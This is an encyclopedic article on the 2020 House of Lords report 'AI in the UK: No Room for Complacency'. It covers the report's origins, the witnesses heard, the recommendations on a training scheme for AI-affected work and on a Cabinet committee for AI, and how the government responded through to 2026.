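# The 2020 House of Lords report "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency" on jobs, skills and the coordination of AI strategy

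## How the report came about and what it covers

*AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* is a report on the British government's artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The Liaison Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published it on 18 December 2020. The committee, which oversees the other Lords committees, wanted to know how far ministers had acted on an earlier Lords report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, published in April 2018.

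In the report, members of the Lords asked the government for a training scheme to help people work alongside AI and automation. They also asked for a Cabinet committee, a standing group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, with a five-year AI strategy as its first task. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's announcement of the report, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), puts better coordination at the top, next to the practical application of ethics, and lists jobs and skills further down, under "other findings".

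### The 2018 inquiry and the problem of follow-up

The earlier report came from the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary committee chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. In spring 2017, 45 members of the Lords submitted proposals for temporary committees, alone or jointly, and the Liaison Committee turned down 33 proposals, according to the debate that Parallel Parliament reprinted as *Monday 3rd April 2017* (2017). It chose AI, along with citizenship, political polling and a review of a 2006 Act on the countryside.

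The inquiry was a large one. Its witnesses included the computer scientists Dame Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and companies such as Dyson, Fujitsu and Ocado, and in the UK Parliament's *AI oral evidence volume* the numbered questions run past 220. The committee decided against a single law for all AI and recommended that the government look for gaps in existing regulation. It also proposed five principles for an AI code, which the Bishop of Oxford, one of its members, went through again in a later Lords debate that Parallel Parliament reprinted as *Wednesday 25th May 2022* (2022):

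- AI should serve the common good.
- It should be intelligible and fair.
- It should not diminish people's data rights or privacy.
- All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside it.
- It should never hold autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The right to education bears most directly on jobs, and the bishop thought the government's record weakest there.

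The Select Committee ceased to exist after it reported. It was what the Lords now call a special inquiry committee, which typically has 12 members, works for around ten months and dissolves once it has published its findings, as Randalls Monitoring's *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025) explains. The government replies to the report within weeks, when it can describe its intentions but few results. By the time there are results to examine, there is no committee to write to ministers or call them to meetings. Its former members can still ask questions in the House, but only as individuals.

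The Lords took up this weakness in a review of all its investigative committees, which reported in July 2019. Connolly (2022), in *A history of select committee scrutiny in the House of Lords*, calls it the most comprehensive review of the system the House had ever published. Lord McFall, who chaired the Liaison Committee, presented the results on 3 October 2019, in a debate that Parallel Parliament reprinted as *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)* (2019). He told the House that critics had pointed to the limited capacity for follow-up once a special inquiry committee disbands. Under the remedy he described, the former chair may ask the Liaison Committee to reopen the subject. If it agrees, it co-opts the former chair and three former members, holds a few evidence sessions and publishes a short report. The government must respond to that report as it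 would to any other.

### From the letter of January 2020 to the report

AI was the first subject to go through the new procedure. McFall wrote to the government on 30 January 2020 to ask what progress it had made on the 2018 recommendations. On 26 February his committee, the House of Lords Liaison Committee, considered five requests for a full follow-up, which it listed in its *Decisions Document* (2020). It chose AI and political polling over the rural economy, sexual violence in conflict, and soft power.

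The government took six and a half months to answer the letter. Amanda Solloway, the science minister, signed the reply on 14 August and attributed the delay to "extraordinary times", five months into the COVID-19 pandemic (Solloway, 2020). She answered the committee's questions one by one, including how far the government had got with data trusts (independent bodies that decide who may use the data that several organisations hold) and how many employers had passed on money from the apprenticeship levy, a charge on large employers that pays for training. The reply was the government's account of its own performance, based on material from officials in each department, and the hearings gave the peers a chance to test it.

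All three took place by video link on the morning of 14 October 2020. The committee had published its likely questions two days earlier, in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *AI in the UK* (2020), and the themes of its later demands were already there: the effect of AI on the labour market, whether the various public bodies worked together effectively, and the government's priorities for the next one, three and five years. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions Document* (2020) for that day gives the programme:

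| Start | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 9.30 | Present and predicted impact of AI | Dame Wendy Hall (University of Southampton), Michael Wooldridge (University of Oxford), Daniel Susskind (economist, Balliol College, Oxford) |
| 10.15 | Ethics, governance and regulation | Simon McDougall (Deputy Information Commissioner), Carly Kind (Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI), Roger Taylor (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation) |
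| 11.00 | Government policy | Amanda Solloway and Caroline Dinenage (ministers), Lorna Gratton (senior official for digital and technology policy) |

McFall opened each session and handed over to Clement-Jones. Four other former members of the Select Committee also attended, one more than the procedure provided for: Lord Hollick, Lord St John of Bletso, Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford. Clement-Jones began by asking Hall and Wooldridge the same question they had answered three years before, about the biggest opportunities and risks of the next five years. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) of the first hearing shows that Wooldridge stood by his earlier predictions. One of the risks he named was complacency, a word the peers later applied to ministers, but he meant that people trust a brittle program over their own judgement.

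Some of this evidence can be traced in the report. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) records Kind telling the second hearing that about 100 ethical codes and guidelines for AI had appeared since 2017, and that the difficulty now was applying them. The report likewise concludes that the debate on ethics should move from what the principles are to how developers and users put them into practice.

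However, the exercise was limited as research. The transcripts contain 20 numbered questions, fewer than a tenth of the 2018 total. Many participants also had a stake in the bodies under discussion. Taylor chaired the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Bishop of Oxford sat on its board, while Hall chaired the institute that Kind directed. The nine witnesses included no employer, trade union or training provider, an important gap for a report with recommendations about work. The hearings were better suited to the narrower purpose of making two ministers account in public for what their departments had done since 2018.

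The report came out nine weeks later under the Liaison Committee's name. The committee's records show the five visitors attending only for the evidence, but Clement-Jones clearly regarded the report as theirs too. In 2022 he called it "our follow-up report" and thanked staff of both committees for bringing "the band" back together.

The report is short, and its conclusions are in numbered paragraphs that run to 96. The peers noted that AI had spread since 2018, to facial recognition in some police forces and to pandemic projects, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton pointed out in *House of Lords liaison committee report on AI published*. Besides jobs and coordination, the report covers public understanding of data, ethical standards, regulation, a chief data officer for government, the definition of autonomous weapons, and visas for researchers.

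### The bodies of 2020 and what a Cabinet committee would add

By 2020 several organisations had a hand in AI policy:

- The AI Council was a committee of outside experts from business, the public sector and universities that had advised the government since 2019.
- The Office for AI coordinated policy and served as the council's secretariat. Two departments shared it: the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS).
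- The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised government and regulators on the use of data and AI.
- The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, did research and wrote the government's guidance on AI ethics and safety.
- The Government Digital Service, part of the Cabinet Office, looked after the use of AI within government itself.

The peers commended the government for this range of bodies, but none of the five could settle a dispute between departments. Each secretary of state runs a department with its own budget and legal powers, and none can give orders to another. When they disagree, the matter goes to the Cabinet, the group of senior ministers under the Prime Minister, or more often to one of its committees. The Prime Minister decides which committees exist, who sits on them and who chairs them. A committee's decision has the authority of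 the full Cabinet, and by the convention of collective responsibility every minister must support it in public or resign.

The AI Council could only advise, and ministers were free to ignore its recommendations. A coordinating unit such as the Office for AI can write guidance and bring together officials from different departments, but its civil servants cannot overrule another department's minister. Even a single minister for AI, with a department and a duty to answer to Parliament, would have to persuade the ministers who controlled other departments' budgets. In 2020 the UK had no single minister for AI. Dinenage at DCMS and Solloway at BEIS, neither of them in the Cabinet, shared responsibility for AI policy, and a third minister, in the Cabinet Office, was responsible for the Government Digital Service.

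A Cabinet committee has its own drawbacks for holding a government to account. It meets in private, its papers stay closed for years, and a Prime Minister can abolish it without asking Parliament.

### What a Lords report can compel

A Lords committee can require the government to respond to its report. The government has two months to do so, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted of a later Lords report on large language models. The committee's recommendations have no legal force, even when they use the word "must". It cannot create a Cabinet committee or a training scheme, and it has no say over spending or appointments.

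The government responded a few days after that limit. DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is dated 24 February 2021, though Parliament's list of the inquiry's papers, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), gives 22 February. Dinenage and Solloway, the ministers who had given evidence in October, signed the response and addressed it to Clement-Jones and, in its title, to the select committee, which had dissolved almost three years before. The document reprints the recommendations word for word and responds to each group in turn, so readers can see where ministers agreed, changed the subject or put off a decision.

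The government neither refused nor carried out two of the report's lesser recommendations. The peers wrote that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, must develop an AI training course for other regulators and have it running by July 2021. Ministers passed the idea to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations, and wrote that its discussions "may result" in a course. The peers also wanted immediate steps to appoint a chief data officer. DCMS responded by naming three new digital leaders, none of whom had that title. The government treated the proposed Cabinet committee in much the same way, and Clement-Jones told the Lords in 2022 that ministers "did not agree to create a committee".

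The House debates a committee report after the government has replied to it. McFall's review had recommended holding these debates within three months of a report's publication, so that the discussion would still be relevant. Members debated this report on 25 May 2022, 17 months after publication, in Grand Committee, which sits away from the main chamber. The motion was to "take note" of the report, which lets members discuss it without deciding anything. The delay allowed them to compare the government's promises with more than a year of its conduct. Clement-Jones found the evidence of success "clearly mixed". Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, was harsher. He thought the long response on the definition of autonomous weapons was enough by itself to justify the word "complacency" in the report's title.

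## Jobs and skills: the forecasts, the recommendation and the results

### What the witnesses of 2020 expected

At the first hearing on 14 October 2020, Lord Hollick recalled that estimates in the original inquiry had ranged from 10% to 50% of jobs at risk from AI. According to the business news site Verdict's summary of the 2018 report, the range covered the next 10 to 20 years, so it cannot be judged before 2028. It was also too wide to plan with, because colleges could probably handle a loss of 10% of jobs over two decades by adding places to existing courses, while a loss of 50% would require a different system of adult education and perhaps of benefits.

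In the transcript, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Hollick asked for an update, and the economist Daniel Susskind was the most worried of the three witnesses. He thought the pandemic had increased the threat of automation, partly because it had brought a recession. In the United States, about 88% of middle-skilled job losses had come within a year of a recession. The virus also gave employers another reason to automate, since machines do not fall ill or have to self-isolate. For the time being, the state was discouraging this by paying up to 80% of the wages of furloughed workers, who at one point numbered 9.4 million, or about a third of all employees. Susskind feared what employers would do when the payments stopped.

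Susskind's argument had a gap, because the American figure concerns middle-skilled jobs and he feared most for low-paid workers. Their jobs had been hard to automate because they require dexterity or contact with customers. The virus gave employers a reason to replace these workers, but it did not make their work easier to automate. Susskind himself warned that the American evidence did not apply equally well elsewhere.

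Dame Wendy Hall thought jobs would disappear more slowly than the forecasts predicted. She told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that some companies were "not even digital" and that the pandemic had left many without the money to invest. She was more worried about skills, for which she thought the country was "nowhere near ready". Part of the difficulty was that the new jobs, such as auditing algorithms or checking data for bias, hardly existed yet. Anyone who was not a machine learning programmer would find few AI jobs to apply for.

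Michael Wooldridge, who placed himself closer to Hall than to Susskind, expected AI to change work more than abolish it. He gave radiology as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, had said roughly that medical schools might as well stop training radiologists. Wooldridge guessed, without figures, that no radiologist had lost a job to AI since, because reading X-rays is only part of a job that also involves judgement and dealing with patients. He was "not at all optimistic" about the next 10 to 20 years for call centres, where staff mostly follow a script and need human intelligence only to understand the caller.

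### Schools, teachers and apprentices

Susskind also complained that primary and secondary curricula did not reflect what was happening in AI and conveyed none of the excitement of the field. Solloway had already set out the government's position on this in a letter in August. Ministers had put £84 million into a National Centre for Computing Education, with 34 regional hubs and free training for up to 8,000 secondary teachers by July 2022. The aim was to help teachers deliver what she called "the new computing curriculum", which dated from 2012.

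For adults, the letter listed 2,500 university places on courses that retrain graduates of other subjects in AI and data science, with 1,000 scholarships for students from under-represented backgrounds. A programme of industry-backed master's degrees had created just over 70 places. Employers had funded 910 apprenticeships in 2018/19 by passing on money from the apprenticeship levy, though these were not specifically in AI.

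The peers had also asked what proportion of apprentices in technology companies went on to full-time jobs. Solloway replied that 91% of all 277,000 people who completed an apprenticeship in 2016/17 had stayed in work or education. Because this figure covers apprentices in every industry, it doesn't show what happened to those in technology companies. The government soon answered the peers' main request on jobs in the same way, giving a national total instead of the detail they wanted.

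### Paragraphs 45 and 46

The peers gave their conclusions on work in two paragraphs of the 2020 report. In paragraph 45 they wrote that it was unclear how AI would affect jobs, but that change was certain and complacency could leave people unprepared for it. In paragraph 46 they asked the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk and the skills gaps in those industries. They also wanted a "specific training scheme" to help people work alongside AI and automation.

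The House of Lords Liaison Committee borrowed two of Wooldridge's sentences for its announcement of the report, saying that AI would become embedded in everything and would not necessarily make huge numbers of people redundant. The committee left out the qualification he had added in the hearing, "but it will make people redundant".

According to the announcement, around 10% of British adults had not used the internet in 2018. A scheme for working alongside AI would be of little use to them until they had learned the basics. The peers also asked the government to improve the country's general digital skills.

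Paragraph 46 was a weak instruction to government. The peers set no deadline for the workforce scheme, although they set one for the regulators' course. They also set no budget or number of trainees, and did not say who should design the scheme. The nature of the scheme was open to interpretation too. A law firm's summary, JD Supra's *UK House of Lords AI Report*, described the proposal as an expanded national retraining scheme, which a government could satisfy by spending more on general courses.

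The AI Council was also poorly placed to do its part. Solloway had told the peers in August that the council had paused its working group on skills and diversity soon after its meeting of 9 March 2020, to help with the response to COVID-19. Five months later the council was still reviewing its priorities. The group had also chosen to focus on getting more people, and a wider range of people, to study and work in AI, while the peers were asking about workers in other industries, most of whom would never build an AI system.

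### The government's reply

In its February 2021 response, DCMS agreed that preparing people for the future labour market was "critically important". It cited research by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suggesting that around 7.5% of jobs could be at high risk of automation. It also cited a World Economic Forum estimate that robotics, automation and AI would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 and create 133 million, a net gain of 58 million.

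Neither number shows which industries are at risk, and the 7.5% is a share of all jobs. DCMS acknowledged in a footnote that this figure dated from March 2019, before the pandemic that Susskind thought had increased the danger. Solloway had said in her August letter that the ONS expected to update its automation estimates that summer, but the reply still used the older figure.

The global forecast was even less relevant. More than half of its period had passed by the time DCMS used it, including a year of lockdowns that forecasters in 2018 had not foreseen. A net gain can also hide large losses, because the people who lose the old jobs are often not the people who get the new ones. The economist Carl-Benedikt Frey gave an example in July 2026 in evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said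 that digital technology turned bankers into relationship managers but may have done nothing for the people who used to work behind the counter.

The rest of the reply was a list of programmes:

- The Lifetime Skills Guarantee offered adults free college courses, and a new loan system would let them study in stages.
- A £2.5 billion National Skills Fund was to help people back into work after the pandemic or into better-paid jobs.
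- The Skills Toolkit, a collection of free online courses, covered digital skills and numeracy.
- The government had committed £8 million to digital boot camps (short intensive courses) and £3 million to a training fund for Greater Manchester and Lancashire.

AI appeared mainly in the training of specialists, through doctorates, master's degrees and the conversion courses, and in new AI apprenticeships. Caroline Dinenage had told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that two free AI courses, one for beginners and one at intermediate level, would soon join the Skills Toolkit. These were probably the closest thing to what the peers wanted, but the reply did not mention them. It described the toolkit as launched "earlier this year" and "being expanded today", although Dinenage had described it as an existing service the previous October. The passage looks like text from a 2020 announcement that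 nobody had updated.

The peers had asked the AI Council to identify which jobs were in danger, and a right to retrain is most useful to people who know that theirs is. There is still a reasonable case for general programmes. If nobody knows which jobs will go, a broad right to retrain lets people respond to whatever happens, whereas a course on a particular AI tool soon goes out of date. DCMS did not make that case, and it would not have met the peers' request.

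In the May 2022 debate, Lord Clement-Jones was still unconvinced that the pace and scale of the government's work matched the challenge. He welcomed the new loans but called the local partnerships and boot camps "greatly underresourced and only a patchwork", according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who had served on the 2018 committee, thought the danger was that new jobs would come and people would be unprepared for them, not that there would be mass unemployment.

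### Who maps the risk in 2026

The government's AI and the Future of Work Unit published a first assessment of AI and the labour market in January 2026, five years after the peers' request. The Labour MP Justin Madders told the Business and Trade Committee that officials sort jobs by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI can do, and by complementarity, meaning how far AI helps the worker instead of taking over. Jobs with high exposure and low complementarity are the most vulnerable. Wooldridge's two examples fit this scheme. AI can do much of the work of both a radiologist and a call handler who follows a script, but it makes the radiologist better at the job and leaves the call handler with little to add.

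Several witnesses at the July hearing doubted how far such a map could guide policy. Frey argued that counting the tasks a machine can do is misleading, because firms often reorganise the work first. Factory owners broke craftsmen's work into simpler steps and then brought in machines, rather than using robots that copied the craftsmen's movements. Baroness Lane-Fox, a former president of the British Chambers of Commerce, said that anyone claiming a clear view of the next three to five years was probably wrong. She wanted training for everyone and less worry about particular sectors.

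The situation of taxi drivers is a good reason to keep the map. Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation, compared them with administrative staff in finance, who are also exposed but have clearer routes into other jobs. London has about 100,000 private hire drivers, and Adam Cantwell-Corn, who put the unions' case, knew of no substantial plan for them as driverless cars arrive. In American cities such as Phoenix, he said, the drivers who remained were taking home around 10% less. Training for everyone would reach these drivers too, but ministers would not learn from it that the drivers need income support or a new trade sooner than most.

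By July 2026 the government had not finished the second part of the peers' request, which concerned the skills gaps in each industry. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told the Business and Trade Committee that the government would publish sector-by-sector jobs plans covering workforce needs and the effects of AI. "AI champions" for these sectors had already published reports. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, summed up the minister's position as "We are figuring it out", and McDougall accepted that there was an element of that. The plans cover the sectors in the industrial strategy, which the government chose for their potential to grow. The peers, however, had asked about the industries most at risk, and a shrinking industry outside the strategy could be left without a plan.

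In UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), a written answer of 30 November, the employment minister Andrew Western reported an extra £23 million for an AI Economics Institute that will study how the effects of AI differ between regions, generations and social groups. The Commons committee, now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, drew on the workforce hearings for *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, but that report is about the safety of AI models rather than jobs.

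### What training exists

The training scheme, AI Skills Boost, has come closest to what the peers asked for. It offers free AI courses to every adult in the UK, and the government wants to equip 10 million workers with AI skills by 2030. That is roughly a third of all employees, and far more ambitious than anything in the 2021 reply. Western restated the target in his answer to Parliament but did not say how many people had completed a course, so it is hard to judge whether the programme is on track or how much workers can do after finishing it.

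Phil Smith of Skills England, the government's skills agency, described the rest of the system to the Business and Trade Committee in July. Employers can use levy money for three new AI modules of 30 hours each. There are also AI apprenticeships, and some of the 700 or so other apprenticeship standards include AI, but a plumbing apprentice, for example, is probably not learning about it. Smith thought that the government's own work on AI skills was fragmented and that the system had "a long way to go".

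He also explained why a fixed course might not last. At the first of three recent meetings in Downing Street, people wanted to teach prompt engineering, which means wording requests to an AI model. By the third, they wanted to teach the management of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. One answer is to teach people how to work with AI in general rather than with a particular model. McDougall described a new apprenticeship for AI practitioners in these terms.

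Researchers outside government still see a skills shortage. Grant (2026), in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, a report for the Learning and Work Institute, estimated that AI could raise productivity by up to £80 billion by 2035, but judged that British workers did not yet have the skills to achieve this. The older shortage of basic digital skills also persists. FutureDotNow, a charity that works with employers to close that gap, described it to MPs in May in its *Evidence for the Business and Trade Select Committee* (2026).

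Susskind's complaint still applies to schools. Julia Adamson of the British Computer Society told the Business and Trade Committee that pupils leaving at 18 in 2026 had followed a computing curriculum written in 2012. A new curriculum that includes AI and data science is due in 2028, and the first 18-year-olds to have taken both the new GCSE and a subsequent A-level will leave in 2033. Lauren Thorpe, a former computing teacher who now helps run a group of schools, was less concerned about the delay. She said that good schools already teach AI without waiting for new qualifications, and that a detailed national syllabus would soon be out of date again. Her point is persuasive for those schools, but pupils elsewhere depend more on the official curriculum.

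### What has happened to jobs so far

The most important British finding on employment, from the January assessment, is that hiring has fallen faster in occupations more exposed to AI, though it remains unclear whether AI is the cause. A minister reported the finding to the Lords in April, in a debate reprinted as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A fall in hiring hurts young people first, because firms that need fewer staff usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone.

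Smith was cautious about blaming AI for young people's difficulties, telling the Business and Trade Committee that some studies found a strong effect and others contradicted them. Apprenticeships had shifted towards older workers, and some employers were citing AI to explain cuts they would have made anyway. Adamson said AI could still be doing harm, because when it takes over the routine tasks of a graduate's first job, employers begin to expect more experience from applicants for the remaining work. Byrne concluded that "we do not know", which is a fair reading of the evidence the committee heard.

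Employers' own expectations are a weaker guide, because employers may change their minds. In a November 2025 survey by the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, the professional body for human resources, 17% of UK employers expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year. Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025) records a peer putting this figure to ministers. Ministers are acting on the risk to young people without waiting for proof. Westminster Brief's *Employment* (2026) reports that a minister told the Lords in July about TechFirst, a £187 million digital skills programme, and about a £20 million alliance of employers, unions and young people to redesign junior jobs in the digital sector.

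Of the forecasts made in 2020, Hall's has been the most accurate so far. Frey told the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that AI was having little effect on the labour market outside a few areas such as translation and coding, which is close to the slow pace Hall expected. Hall's view of skills has also held up. When an MP asked whether the adult training system was fit for the future, Smith replied that it was not yet in place.

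Wooldridge's prediction about call centres came true sooner than he had suggested. Cantwell-Corn told the same inquiry that British Gas was about to make 500 call-centre workers redundant, partly because customers now used AI chatbots. The work had also changed for the staff who stayed. They were getting the angriest callers and the hardest problems, and the company had refused to discuss higher pay for it.

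Susskind's forecast of which workers were most at risk has fared worse. He feared most for low-paid workers in face-to-face jobs and thought many white-collar workers were safer because they could work from home. But the first clear effects of AI have been on translators and programmers, who can work from anywhere. It is too early to judge his larger concern, that more and more people will be unable to find well-paid work over the century. Frey expects outright automation to come later, probably in transport and logistics, which employ many of the manual workers Susskind had in mind.

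## The proposed Cabinet committee and the committee created in 2026

### Who was responsible for AI in 2020

Before the ministers' hearing on 14 October 2020, Amanda Solloway, the science minister, had officials draw up a grid showing which parts of government did what on AI. She told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that she had been "not quite sure where everything sat". She read out the entries on AI policy, the introduction of AI across government and government's use of data, and offered to send the committee the rest.

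Responsibility for other subjects was spread across more departments. In its reply to the peers, DCMS named four that had to plan for the effects of automation, including the education and local government departments.

In her letter of August 2020, Solloway explained how the government kept the advisory bodies in touch. Two board members of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) sat on the AI Council, as did the head of the Alan Turing Institute. One of the institute's programme directors sat on the CDEI's board, and the two organisations spoke regularly at every level, from their chairs down. The AI Council's working groups also advised other parts of government, so that each department would not need its own AI council.

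These arrangements helped people find out what other bodies were doing, but the AI Council met rarely. Solloway counted one formal meeting, in September 2019, and one informal meeting that December, although elsewhere in the letter she mentioned another in March 2020. The Council's chair was expected to meet the two secretaries of state once a year.

A ministerial group on how regulation should adapt to new technologies had met in October 2018 and February 2019. When the peers asked whether the group still existed, Solloway replied with those two dates and a list of measures from the white paper it had recommended.

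The people running the system were fairly content with it. Roger Taylor, who chaired the CDEI, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that the bodies talked regularly and that coordination was going well. Simon McDougall, the Deputy Information Commissioner, thought "so far, so good". Lorna Gratton, the senior official at the third hearing, thought departments were working together well and cited the number of guidance documents they had published.

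Those documents were not reaching many of the people who needed them. Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute described a disconnect between the principles central government adopted and what councils could put into practice. Her institute had found that councils lacked the money, staff and guidance to use algorithms ethically. Taylor agreed that there was "significant variation in practice". Gratton, who had listened to this evidence, called it "slightly disappointing" and promised to look into it.

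At the first hearing, the House of Lords Liaison Committee asked each witness for one recommendation. Dame Wendy Hall said the Office for AI should be strengthened so that it could work across government, which she said was hard for it to do. She added, "Please, government, listen to your AI Council." Hall had an interest in the matter because she was a member of the council.

### What the peers asked for

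The peers went further than Hall. They praised the range of advisory bodies in paragraph 71, but wrote in paragraph 72 that there must be more and better coordination and that "it must start at the top". They wanted a Cabinet committee whose terms of reference would cover the strategic direction of AI policy and the use of data and technology by national and local government. The second subject was a sensible response to Kind's evidence about councils.

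None of the nine witnesses had asked for a Cabinet committee. The House of Lords Liaison Committee came up with the idea itself, reasoning that ministers now seemed aware of the need for coordination but that coordination had to happen at a higher and more influential level. The peers did not say who should chair the Cabinet committee, which ministers should belong to it or how often it should meet.

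The councils' problem illustrates what such a committee would change. Suppose the Office for AI had wanted every council to test an algorithm for bias before using it to assess housing applications. It could have written guidance and invited officials from the ministry for local government to discuss it. If that ministry's secretary of state had decided that councils could not afford the tests, the Office for AI could not have overruled the decision or offered any money. Its own ministers, at DCMS and BEIS, could only have written to ask their colleague to reconsider.

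If there had been a Cabinet committee, the ministers for AI would have put a costed proposal to it. The Treasury would have commented on the money and the local government ministry on what councils could manage. Ministers would then have debated the proposal in the same meeting, and the chair would have summed up the decision. Cabinet Office officials would have recorded the decision and which department had to carry it out. It would have bound even a secretary of state who had argued against it. The committee might also have rejected the proposal, in which case the Office for AI could have stopped working on it.

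A committee still can't place a new legal duty on councils, which Parliament would have to pass. Its decisions that cost money also achieve little unless the Treasury agrees to pay.

### The missing Chief Data Officer

In paragraph 79, the peers asked for a Chief Data Officer to promote AI in public services and make sure that officials used public data safely. According to the House of Lords Liaison Committee, the government had already listed the appointment in 2017 among its priorities for the period to 2020.

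The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, had complained about the vacancy in 2019. Global Government Forum's *UK MPs call for ‘long overdue’ change in government’s approach to data* reports criticisms similar to those the peers made about AI a year later. The MPs could not tell who was responsible for improving the government's use of data. Senior officials had told them that they wanted the "conditions for success" in place before appointing anyone. This is partly reasonable, because a Chief Data Officer without authority over departments would achieve little, but officials could use the same reasoning to delay the appointment indefinitely.

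In the meantime, the government relied on a committee of officials. In a written answer reprinted by Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office said that a cross-government Data Advisory Board, chaired by the chief executive of the civil service, provided strategic oversight of departments' data. ITPro's *Government data strategy 'fragmented and rudderless'* reports that the MPs found attendance by senior officials to be poor. DCMS was responsible for data policy and the Government Digital Service for data standards. Neither DCMS nor the Cabinet Office had made much progress on a data strategy announced in 2018. The MPs concluded that improvement across government depended on "persistent and firm pressure from the centre of government".

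The government had already tried to coordinate a similar subject through a board of officials, and the senior people had stayed away. This is better evidence for the peers' proposal than anything their witnesses told them.

### Dinenage's case for shared responsibility

Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, defended the existing arrangement at the House of Lords Liaison Committee's October hearing. She conceded that Solloway's grid looked quite complicated, but said of the division of responsibilities, "I see that as a strength."

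Her argument came from experience, as she was in her sixth government department. When she first became a minister, she had been terrified to find that departments, and even parts of the same department, worked in isolation. As a health minister, she had published a strategy for carers, people who look after a relative or friend. The first draft took only the health department's point of view and did not deal with schoolchildren who were carers or carers who depended on the welfare system. She brought in colleagues from across government, and seven ministers from seven departments signed the final version.

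Baroness Rock then asked whether there should be a dedicated minister for AI. Dinenage replied that if one person in one department were responsible for everything, the other departments "may slightly disengage". She said AI would affect every part of government, so every department needed to feel responsible for it. Lord Clement-Jones called this "the most sophisticated argument" he had yet heard against a single AI minister, and Dinenage said it was based on bitter experience.

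The health department unintentionally left out young carers because schools were another department's business. A department for AI could easily make the same mistake about teachers or benefit claimants, which is a good argument against putting AI in one department and expecting the others to follow.

But the carers example supports a Cabinet committee, and the argument does not count against one. The strategy improved because seven departments had to agree on a single text. A Cabinet committee makes this process of agreement permanent, so it doesn't depend on one minister deciding to call colleagues together. It also meets again after everyone has signed, when departments have to find the money and some lose interest.

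Dinenage's approach also depended on personal relations. She told the peers that it would work as long as ministers communicated well and got on with each other, "which luckily Amanda and I do". Both had left their posts in a reshuffle within a year.

Her worry could still apply to a committee. Secretaries of state can send junior ministers in their place, and a committee of stand-ins soon loses its influence, as the Data Advisory Board had. The best protection is a chair whom senior ministers do not want to disappoint. The peers' proposal therefore had a real gap, because it did not say who should chair the committee.

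### The reply of February 2021

In its reply, DCMS repeated Dinenage's position. The government wanted every department to understand what AI could do for its own work, and shared responsibility would help spread the benefits.

The department's one example was NHSX, the digital innovation team in the health service. The government had created NHSX in 2019 to bring together digital work that had been divided between the health department and the NHS, so its history is at least as good an argument for putting someone in charge as for the department's position.

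On the Cabinet committee, DCMS said the government was considering the AI Council's recommendation of a national AI strategy, and that such a strategy would cover governance, including "at Government Department and Cabinet committee levels". The peers had wanted a committee that would commission a strategy, but the government proposed to decide first whether to have a strategy, and might then use it to consider whether to have a committee. This removed the main advantage of the peers' plan, since departments would write the strategy without a group of senior ministers to settle their disagreements.

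On 12 January, the Cabinet Office had announced the three digital leaders whom DCMS named in its answer to paragraph 79. Paul Willmott would chair a new Central Digital and Data Office, Joanna Davinson would run it, and Tom Read would head the Government Digital Service. They were to review the government's digital and data work as a whole. Their remit covered some of what the peers wanted from a Chief Data Officer, but having three people made it less clear whom Parliament should hold responsible for the safe use of public data. DCMS did not explain why it had not filled the post.

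The government eventually filled the post of Government Chief Data Officer. Aimee Smith held it in February 2026, when she gave evidence to MPs at a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing, published as *Data security across Government* (2026).

### Changes in the machinery, 2021 to 2026

Four months after the reply, in June 2021, Boris Johnson created a Cabinet committee called the National Science and Technology Council, which he chaired. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, led a new office in the Cabinet Office to support it. This was the closest the government came to the peers' proposal before 2026. But AI was only one of many subjects the council covered, and its job was to set national priorities for science and technology, not to oversee how local councils used data. In May 2022 Clement-Jones still described his request for a committee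 as refused, so he evidently did not think the council met it. Later that year Liz Truss dropped the council as Prime Minister, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, brought it back.

Sunak made a larger change in February 2023, when he created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and gave it the AI responsibilities that DCMS and BEIS had shared. The AI Council ended the same year, and the new department soon absorbed the Office for AI. After the 2024 election, the Labour government moved the Government Digital Service there too, making one secretary of state responsible for most of the entries Solloway had read out.

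This ended the split between DCMS and BEIS in a way that neither side had proposed in 2020, but it also came close to the arrangement Dinenage had warned about. There is little evidence on whether other departments then lost interest. At the February 2026 hearing, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee needed four witnesses from three departments (DSIT, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office) to cover the security of government data. In July, the head of the government's skills agency still thought its work on AI skills was fragmented. Both examples show that a single department could not take on everything to do with AI, but neither proves that other departments had disengaged, because security and training would have been other ministers' responsibility under any arrangement.

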